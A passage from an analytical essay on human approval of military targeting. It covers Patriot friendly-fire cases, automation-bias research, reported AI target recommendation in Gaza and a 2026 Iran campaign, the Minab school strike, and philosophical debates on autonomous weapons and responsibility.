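The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White on 2 April. One of two accounts of the shootdown is *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied both shootdowns for the Army. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before launching a missile. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's defence ordered the launchers to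 "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's jet.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the incident. Two Patriot batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made the operators increasingly confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

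Human checks failed in both accounts. In Hawley's account, an officer authorised an attack without realising it, because he didn't know or had forgotten what his order would make the machine do. In Central Command's account, several people confirmed a single mistake. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same error, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

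Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged its missile defence a substantial success. But the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With so many flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to lead Patriot to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, which would have suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

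Crews would also have needed more skill to control the Patriot. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

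Whether this was automation bias is debatable, because the crews relied too much on the machine but the Army had told them to. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies more with the organisation that wrote them than with the operator's psychology. Testing operators for bias won't reveal that kind of fault, since a perfectly attentive crew might still follow the procedure.

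### An invented example: 1,000 nominations

The Patriot crews had to judge one track in about a minute. Software that recommends targets, which armies have used in recent wars, can create a different problem by producing more recommendations than anyone has time to check.

In an invented example, a system nominates 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. One person spending 20 seconds on each target can review the list in about 5.6 hours. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors lets 70 wrong targets through, compared with 10 for a reviewer who catches 90%. But reviewers also reject some correct nominations, and the catch rate means little unless we also know how many.

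| What the reviewer does | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Total approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejects 30% of the list at random | 70 | 270 | 700 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of errors, rejects 2% of correct targets | 70 | 18 | 952 | 7.4% |
| Catches 90% of errors, rejects 20% of correct targets | 10 | 180 | 730 | 1.4% |
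| Catches 90% of errors, rejects 5% of correct targets | 10 | 45 | 865 | 1.2% |

The reviewer who rejects targets at random also catches 30% of the errors without checking anything, but the approved list contains the same proportion of errors as the original. An army that reported only how many nominations its staff rejected would therefore reveal very little about how well they were checking.

The fourth reviewer prevents 60 more wrong strikes than the third, but also loses 162 more correct targets, or 2.7 for each wrong strike prevented. That loss is easy to accept if the correct targets are empty storage sheds that will still be there tomorrow, but much harder to accept if they are launchers about to fire at a city.

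More time would presumably help, but five minutes for each nomination would take 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A faster option would be to take a closer look only at rejected nominations. The fourth reviewer rejects 270, of which 90 are wrong and 180 are correct, so spending five minutes on each would take 22.5 hours. That could recover many of the correct targets, but it would not catch the 10 errors the reviewer has already approved.

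As software improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to keep expecting errors. At 20 seconds per target, a reviewer meets an error about every three minutes if the list contains 100, but only about every 33 minutes if it contains 10. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Accuracy is still worth having. If the software made only 10 errors, a reviewer who approved everything would let through no more wrong targets than the excellent reviewer of the worse list, and would reject no correct ones. But the software's accuracy and the person's vigilance are not two separate safeguards, because greater accuracy tends to make people less vigilant.

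### What makes people check better

Some obvious remedies have done badly in experiments. Skitka tested several in a second study of 144 students, two-thirds of whom worked in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students in training that they must verify everything. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to do, so a colleague whose only job was checking might have helped more. Still, the results are a bad sign for any system whose main safeguard is a second officer's approval.

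Explaining automation bias itself did help. Students who learned about the two errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. The improvement was worthwhile, but they still followed more than two in five. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to remember to doubt an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

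Holding people accountable doesn't automatically make them careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they would be, double-checked more and made fewer errors. This is weak evidence that training people to feel accountable would make them more careful, because the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

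Some of the pilots also "remembered" seeing indications that had never appeared. An officer who sincerely remembers checking the video may therefore be wrong, which is a good reason to have the system record what was on the screen.

Independent evidence is more promising. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it. In the radar strike, the software could withhold its label until the operator had watched the video and recorded an opinion. This would take longer, and it would fail if the video were too poor for anyone to judge. The second source must also be able to give a different result from the first. An intercepted radio signal can contradict an image classifier, but a second classifier trained on the same pictures may well repeat the first one's mistake.

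The way a machine presents its recommendation can improve or worsen people's decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2024 experiment in which people made better decisions when a classifier showed how uncertain it was than when it showed only its prediction. Explanations are riskier. Romeo and Conti found that both simplistic and very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A figure such as "94%" might be useful if testers have shown that the software is right 94% of the time in similar conditions and the operator knows this, but without such tests it is mostly uninformative.

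Training should include cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley wants crews to work through difficult examples that teach them when to trust the system, instead of practising fixed drills until they pass. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer, that staff rotated out before they became really proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. He had warned the Army about this kind of failure in an unpublished paper in 1992.

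Even good training may not keep people alert through long, quiet shifts. The general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect anyone to reliably supervise a complex automated system under those conditions.

Researchers have reproduced automation bias many times, so there is little doubt that it exists. Its size among officers who review real targets is much less certain, because most laboratory subjects were students and the most relevant experiment used cadets and pictures of aircraft. An army could measure the bias in its own staff by mixing target nominations it knows are false into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

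### When people trust machines too little

People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the civilians', far more often than automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. They counted a round as aversion if the AI was right and the participant didn't switch to its answer and, judging by the number of rounds, they seem to have included people who had already answered correctly. They acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

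In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A crew that trusted the machine more might have held fire. Hawley writes that in a large missile attack, operators who insist on checking every track may be too slow to stop the missiles.

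It is hard to give crews simple advice about trusting the computer, because more trust might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, while more doubt might have saved the Tornado. A better rule would take account of which error is worse and whether there is time to find out more. An operator should want strong independent evidence before killing people whom a machine has labelled hostile, but should need very little persuading to wait when the machine identifies the target as a civilian airliner.

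## What has human approval amounted to in recent wars?

Laboratory studies of automation bias count right and wrong answers, but wars produce no such count. Most of what outsiders know about how officers approve targets proposed by software comes from unnamed officials, leaks and official boasts. To judge how much an approval meant, one would want to know what the approver could see, how long they had, whether they could refuse, and whether anyone did.

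### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel reportedly used at least two systems that recommend targets. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender proposes people. Both are decision-support systems, because people carry out the attacks with ordinary weapons.

Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published an investigation in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that the software scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using clues such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

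According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army let staff adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. The known errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

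Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One of them called himself "a stamp of approval". This check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a man with a second-hand phone, because checking only the target's sex can't distinguish them from correct entries.

The number of targets doesn't fully explain why the checks were so short. The same officer said he handled dozens of targets a day. Checking 50 targets for 20 seconds each takes only 17 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed nearly ten minutes for each, though he presumably had other duties. On this account, the army had decided that longer checks weren't worth the time.

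The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. A database that ranks people could be just what the military describes, and hurried officers could still use it as a target list. They also may not have obeyed the directive to examine each target. Abraham's evidence for the 20-second check is serious testimony from several people in a position to know, but they are anonymous, and the military has not published the records that would show how long reviews took. An interviewee also told GZERO Media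 that Israeli forces accepted the machine's recommendations "pretty uncritically" after tests had satisfied them about its margin of error, but the interviewee may have been relying on the same reporting.

In November 2023 the Israeli military publicly described the Gospel as software that recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim that the recommendation completely match the analyst's own identification. A match offers very little reassurance unless the analyst identified the target independently, before seeing the recommendation.

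Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in the 2021 war its targeting "machine" produced 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, and that forces attacked half of them. Nobody has published how many of the machine's targets officers rejected as mistaken. The unattacked half doesn't measure this, because a target can also go unattacked when no aircraft is free or the people there have left.

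### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings many kinds of intelligence together on one screen. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video and later drew protests from Google employees. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon used the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

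Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process in a Palantir video. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, reports that the software can identify possible targets and move them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff previously did this by moving detections between eight or nine systems.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, had a more limited role, as far as anyone has disclosed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. In practice, identifying a point of interest may differ little from proposing a target, since an officer can turn one into the other. The Pentagon kept using Claude during a six-month phase-out that President Trump had ordered in a dispute with Anthropic.

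Stop Killer Robots has published an article about "reports of AI-enabled targeting in Iran", but some of these reports have more direct evidence than others. Some began as inference. Peter Asaro, the campaign's vice chair, told AFP (2026) in early March that the United States and Israel had probably used AI to identify targets, because the planning phase seemed very short and the number of targets large. Other reports rest on official statements. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The same commentary noted that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven.

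US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to The Next Web (2026), and nearly 2,000 in the first 48, according to a coalition of civil society groups cited in JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). By mid-May, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks.

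A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer than that to approve each strike, because many officers can review targets at once and staff had put some targets on lists before the war. Stanley told Congress that "targeting timelines" had fallen from days to seconds, and that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" had fallen from weeks to hours. Neither figure is the time an officer spent deciding whether to approve a strike. The Pentagon has not published that time or the number of refusals.

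### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said at least 175 people were killed, most of them children. Iranian state media later reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building was once part of the base. Central Command officers drew up the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target.

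The information needed to correct the record had existed for years. The newspaper's study of satellite images showed that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, there were three new public entrances and a sports field, and the walls were blue and pink. Staff are supposed to check old data against recent images like these before using it. In a letter of 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the record as early as 2019, and wrote that the school was on a preselected list of "verified targets" (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

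Minab is therefore a poor example of a machine moving too fast for people. The military had several years to notice the playground, although whoever approved the strike may have had little time that morning.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran, for the sake of "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon had built those alerts into its target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike on the Minab school. If they are right, the commanders could have refused to approve the target until someone had checked it, and chose not to. That is almost the opposite of automation bias, because they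 gave too little weight to what the computer displayed.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure was so plain, and its result so foreseeable, that the people responsible could hardly deny at least consciously accepting the risk of hitting civilians. That conclusion depends on who saw the warnings and how they understood them, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

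### Did AI play any part in the Minab strike?

Nobody has shown that AI caused the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Investigators considered whether an AI model or other data-processing software was to blame, but officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. They thought it was a common human mistake. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. According to Military Times, these sources pointed to stale data that people had compiled and fed into Maven.

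Given that last detail, Maven may have played a minor role, passing the false record to the officers who used it, much as a printed list could have, without any algorithm picking out the school. It's also possible that AI ranked the site or matched it with a missile. Central Command declined to comment in March when reporters asked whether AI was involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude, but believed that a human had made the final decision, as the company's principle required.

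The military has also failed to verify a target when no AI was involved. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and gave the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but argues that asking whether it did is too narrow a test. It argues that AI systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements. This could have happened at Minab. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day needs that many targets, which gives its commanders a reason to dismiss a warning that some records are old. CNN's sources described a rush for targets but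 did not say that software had caused it, and the opening day of a war would have been hurried anyway.

There were also fewer people whose main job was to object. In a Senate hearing, Senator Mark Kelly told Cooper he understood that Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). No one can know whether a full team would have caught the error, but such a team might check a site's current use.

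### The September hearing and the military's answer

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They argued that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. Critics applied the warning to recommendation software as well as to weapons that select and engage targets themselves.

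The commission listed five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon. The military had given its answer on other occasions. Cooper said that humans make every final decision, and Stanley said in his May statement that the software improves those decisions. Stanley described analysts who used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies and had to switch between eight disconnected screens. Software that does the searching, he argued, can "amplify human judgment".

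Both sides could be right, depending on what commanders do with the time they save. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 officers work eight hours each and that each target takes three hours to find and one hour to check, so they can handle 40 targets a day. If software does all the finding, the same officers could check 160 targets for an hour each, or the original 40 for four hours each. They could also approve 1,000 targets after less than ten minutes on each. The software would be the same in all three cases, but only the second would give each target a longer check than before. In the statement, Stanley celebrates the number of targets and the speed but gives no figures on how many mistakes people caught.

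Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. This is a sensible protection against a classifier that mistakes a tanker for a radar truck, and it fits the experimental evidence that people check better when they have independent information. But it might not have saved the school in Minab, where the error came from the non-AI source. A rule about the age of the evidence might have helped more.

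The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would instead make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would help close the gap CSIS identified for recommendation software. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules.

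### Semi-autonomous in form, autonomous in effect?

Critics often claim that an approval step can be so weak that the software in effect chooses the targets. The coalition cited by JURIST warned that a "human in the loop" risks becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing at much greater speed. But David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that AI supporting the kill chain is different from AI controlling it, and that what matters is whether people retain appropriate judgement over the use of force.

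Deptula's distinction is useful only if we can tell support from control. The tracking test suggests one way to do this, which is to ask whether the human check would have changed the outcome if the recommendation had been wrong. On Abraham's account of Lavender, it usually would not have if the person on the list was a man. The process would then have been semi-autonomous in form, because an officer authorised each attack, but close to autonomous in choosing which man to attack.

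Even then, people made important decisions. Abraham's sources said that the army at times allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that it often bombed suspects in their family homes. The Israeli military denies that it disregarded the law on proportionality. If the sources are right, much of the killing followed from rules that commanders had set. Better software would have identified militants more accurately, but strikes under those rules would still have killed their neighbours. "Autonomous in effect" fairly describes the individual selections, but it can make the commanders sound less responsible than they were.

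The evidence on the Iran campaign doesn't settle how carefully people approved strikes. The pace of the strikes is consistent with careless approval, but also with a large staff working through lists prepared in advance. Minab isn't good evidence that software was choosing targets, because the reported failure was an old record that people neglected to check.

Minab is better evidence for the other claim, that software can make human decisions better informed. A program that compared the target list with recent satellite images might have flagged the sports field and the new entrances. But the platform reportedly contained alerts that the data was old, and commanders went ahead with the strike. More information helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay a strike because of it. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without Maven, so Stanley's assertion that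 AI is "often" more accurate than an analyst working alone remains unproven. Even if it is correct, we can infer little from it about how accurate an analyst and a machine are when they work together under pressure.

### What remains secret

Investigators gave Central Command the official report on Minab in April, but the Pentagon had released nothing by early July, according to Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Commanders had also not ordered the last of the three standard stages of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One source said that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay arose because failures going back years needed further examination.

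The Senate Armed Services Committee responded by voting to limit the defence secretary's travel money until he released the inquiry, according to Amnesty International USA. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying US officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, has an obvious interest in the story, but the Associated Press (2026) had already quoted an unnamed US official as saying the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

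Some of the missing information may not exist. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, and *The Independent* investigated the case, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

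If that is true, the US military can't tell how often its AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong target, or whether officers reject a machine's bad suggestions more reliably than a colleague's. An encrypted record like the one Gubrud proposed would help only if it included where each suggestion came from and which targets officers refused.

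## Does a human decision make a moral difference?

Better records would show how often officers refuse a machine's suggestions, but not why their decision should matter morally. Suppose an officer selects an enemy soldier and sends a drone to kill him. A few metres away, an identical drone finds and kills another soldier whom nobody selected. Both men are lawful targets, and they die in the same way. If the second killing is worse, it must be because it lacks something the officer contributed to the first.

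### Who answers for the death?

One answer is that the officer can be blamed. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows they are surrendering, and perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

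1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths we cause.
2. We can't justly hold the weapon's programmers or the commanding officer responsible for the deaths it causes.
3. We can't justly hold the machine responsible either.
4. There are no other plausible candidates.
5. So it is wrong to wage war with such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first step as the least we owe an enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill people, we treat them "like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them or why. A weapon is objectionable if typically nobody is to blame for the deaths it causes, but not if this happens only in an occasional accident. Sparrow thinks this lack of responsibility is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

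Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may do things they could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to punish an officer for a choice the officer didn't control. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that might move us to pity. A machine like that would be a moral person, so we would gain nothing by sending it to die in place of a soldier.

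Sparrow's argument doesn't fit well with the official line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. He is concerned with machines that form and revise their own goals, and he says that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A Harpy drone is arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but it leaves no gap in responsibility because the officer who launched it is responsible.

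The argument does not clearly exempt semi-autonomous weapons either. Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, until faster combat and jammed radio links persuade armies to drop the requirement. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot fires because of a wrong label, it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves, even though the pilot made the decision to fire. An officer who approves a strike on a target labeled "radar truck, 94%" is in much the same position.

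Several critics think the second step is false. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to work out who is responsible for what these weapons do. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, thinks our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

For weapons that exist now, the critics seem to be right. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon over a town has a duty to find out what mistakes it tends to make, and can be blamed for taking the risk even though the officer didn't choose which house it would hit. We blame drunk drivers in the same way, consistent with the tracing test. But this is blame for recklessness, which is usually lighter than blame for murder. In Sparrow's example, the machine did something that would have been murder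 if a person had done it, and it is fair to say that nobody is guilty of murder.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could close any remaining responsibility gap by accepting "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would give a court someone to try, but it would do less for the victims' families, because the person who volunteered to take the blame still couldn't tell them why the machine killed their relatives.

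Others dispute the third step. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, and that useful ones will therefore have to respond appropriately when people blame them. Blame would then at least improve the robot's behaviour. Sparrow would presumably reply that correcting a machine is not punishing it. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think people in this debate often talk past each other in this way because they bring in old disagreements about what responsibility is without stating them.

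### Dignity and the soldiers' bargain

A soldier killed without any person selecting him as a target might be wronged even if a general took full responsibility for his death. Peter Asaro, now vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether to take that life. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because they have no morality and cannot die. On this view, a man killed by software because he matches a pattern is treated as an object and cannot appeal to anyone for mercy.

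The dignity argument seems to apply to ordinary weapons too. A gunner who shells a map square twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it, and they can't appeal to the gunner. Anyone who accepts shelling enemy soldiers but objects to autonomous drones on grounds of dignity has to explain why the drones are different.

Skerker and colleagues base their explanation on what soldiers owe one another. On their account, everyone starts with a right not to be killed. Soldiers give up part of that right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gain permission to attack them. But soldiers can give up a right only to someone who can have duties, which requires understanding why human life matters. A machine can't understand this, so soldiers have not given it permission to kill them.

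An officer also can't pass on the permission to kill enemy soldiers. A client who lets an accountant see her financial papers hasn't allowed the accountant to send them to another firm. Similarly, an officer who lets a machine choose which soldiers to kill wrongs those soldiers, even if the officer could lawfully have shot them all.

This exempts semi-autonomous weapons and explains why artillery is acceptable. When a soldier fires a gun, the soldier is the one targeting the enemy. The same is true of a missile that flies a long way to a target an officer has chosen.

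The argument by Skerker and colleagues relies on a controversial theory of war, which assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other. Many philosophers deny this when one side is fighting an unjust war. Skerker and colleagues don't expect to persuade those philosophers and mainly aim to explain why so many people find killing by robot grotesque. One of the three admits to finding it no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

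The exemption also depends on the officer really choosing the target. If the accountant sends the papers to another firm and signs its report without reading it, the signature doesn't make the work the accountant's own. Likewise, an officer who approves every name on a list hasn't obviously chosen the targets, even if the form records that they did.

### Can a machine have the right reasons?

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections meant to hold however much the technology improved. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the first in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). On his account, they argue that a machine can't exercise moral judgement because someone would first have to write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules. Nobody can do this, they argue, because any set of rules will sooner or later give an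 answer that strikes a sensible person as wrong.

Danaher replied that a machine might learn from examples, without anyone writing the rules down. This reply was fairly speculative in 2015, but most AI systems now learn this way, so the objection is much weaker. Machines may still lack moral judgement, but the impossibility of writing down the rules no longer shows that they do.

The second objection is about motives. Christian writers on just war, going back to Augustine, held that a soldier must kill for the right reasons, such as to protect others, and not out of hatred. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine has no reasons because it has no beliefs or desires. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but places no value on human life. Many people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, however accurately they shot. The three philosophers accept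 that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection, so they don't conclude that autonomous weapons are always wrong.

Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that this argument "cuts both ways", since a machine that can't act for good reasons can't act out of revenge or racism either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that weapons that can't act for the wrong reason are morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reason but may not. The choice therefore depends partly on how soldiers actually behave. Rebera and Wood (2025) are more optimistic about soldiers, and argue that the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that soldierly virtues still matter in decisions about killing.

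A semi-autonomous weapon meets the objection only if the person who approves the strike has a good reason for it. The software's recommendation can be a good reason. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a laboratory test acts responsibly if she knows the test is reliable for patients like this one. An officer who knows how the software performed in similar terrain is in much the same position. An officer who approves a target because everyone at that desk approves targets has hardly any more reason for the strike than the machine does.

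### The case for counting mistakes

The opposing view judges a weapon by who dies and how many of those people should not have been killed. Its best-known advocate is Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who thinks machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Machines don't get angry or frightened, and they can hold fire when in doubt because they have no life to protect. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin asks for better conduct than the average soldier's, not moral perfection.

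Arkin bases this comparison mainly on a 2006 study of American troops in the Iraq War by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Troops admitted to war crimes and described others that nobody had reported, and many said they didn't know what counted as a war crime. The study is good evidence that the average soldier behaves worse than armies like to think, but it is no evidence that any particular machine would behave as well as that soldier.

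Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would attack 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. Anyone who insists on using the soldier for the sake of dignity has to explain why dignity justifies 150 more wrongful attacks, and the people under attack might reasonably disagree that it does.

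However, armies can combine the two. If an officer reviews the machine's choices and catches 30% of its errors, the number of wrong attacks falls from 50 to 35. Someone who cares only about results should want the officer to stay, unless the review also blocks or delays so many justified attacks that more people die overall.

On this view, though, the officer is a form of quality control, and there is less reason to keep one as the machine improves. If the machine's error rate fell to 0.5%, the same officer would prevent only 1.5 wrong attacks in 1,000, and would probably be less alert too. The line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy would then be temporary, and how quickly it moved would depend on the setting. It moved decades ago for guns that shoot down missiles at sea, and it may not move for a long time for weapons used in a crowded town.

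*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that the possible benefits of autonomous weapons give strong moral reasons to continue developing them and not to ban them now, but it doesn't claim that armies should use them, all things considered.

The number of attacks also matters, and Arkin's comparison between a robot and a soldier on the same battlefield leaves it out. Some critics worry that leaders who don't have to risk their own soldiers will go to war more readily. A force that attacks the wrong target 5% of the time makes 50 such mistakes in 1,000 attacks. If better machines cut the rate to 2% but lead the government to launch 4,000 attacks, the total rises to 80.

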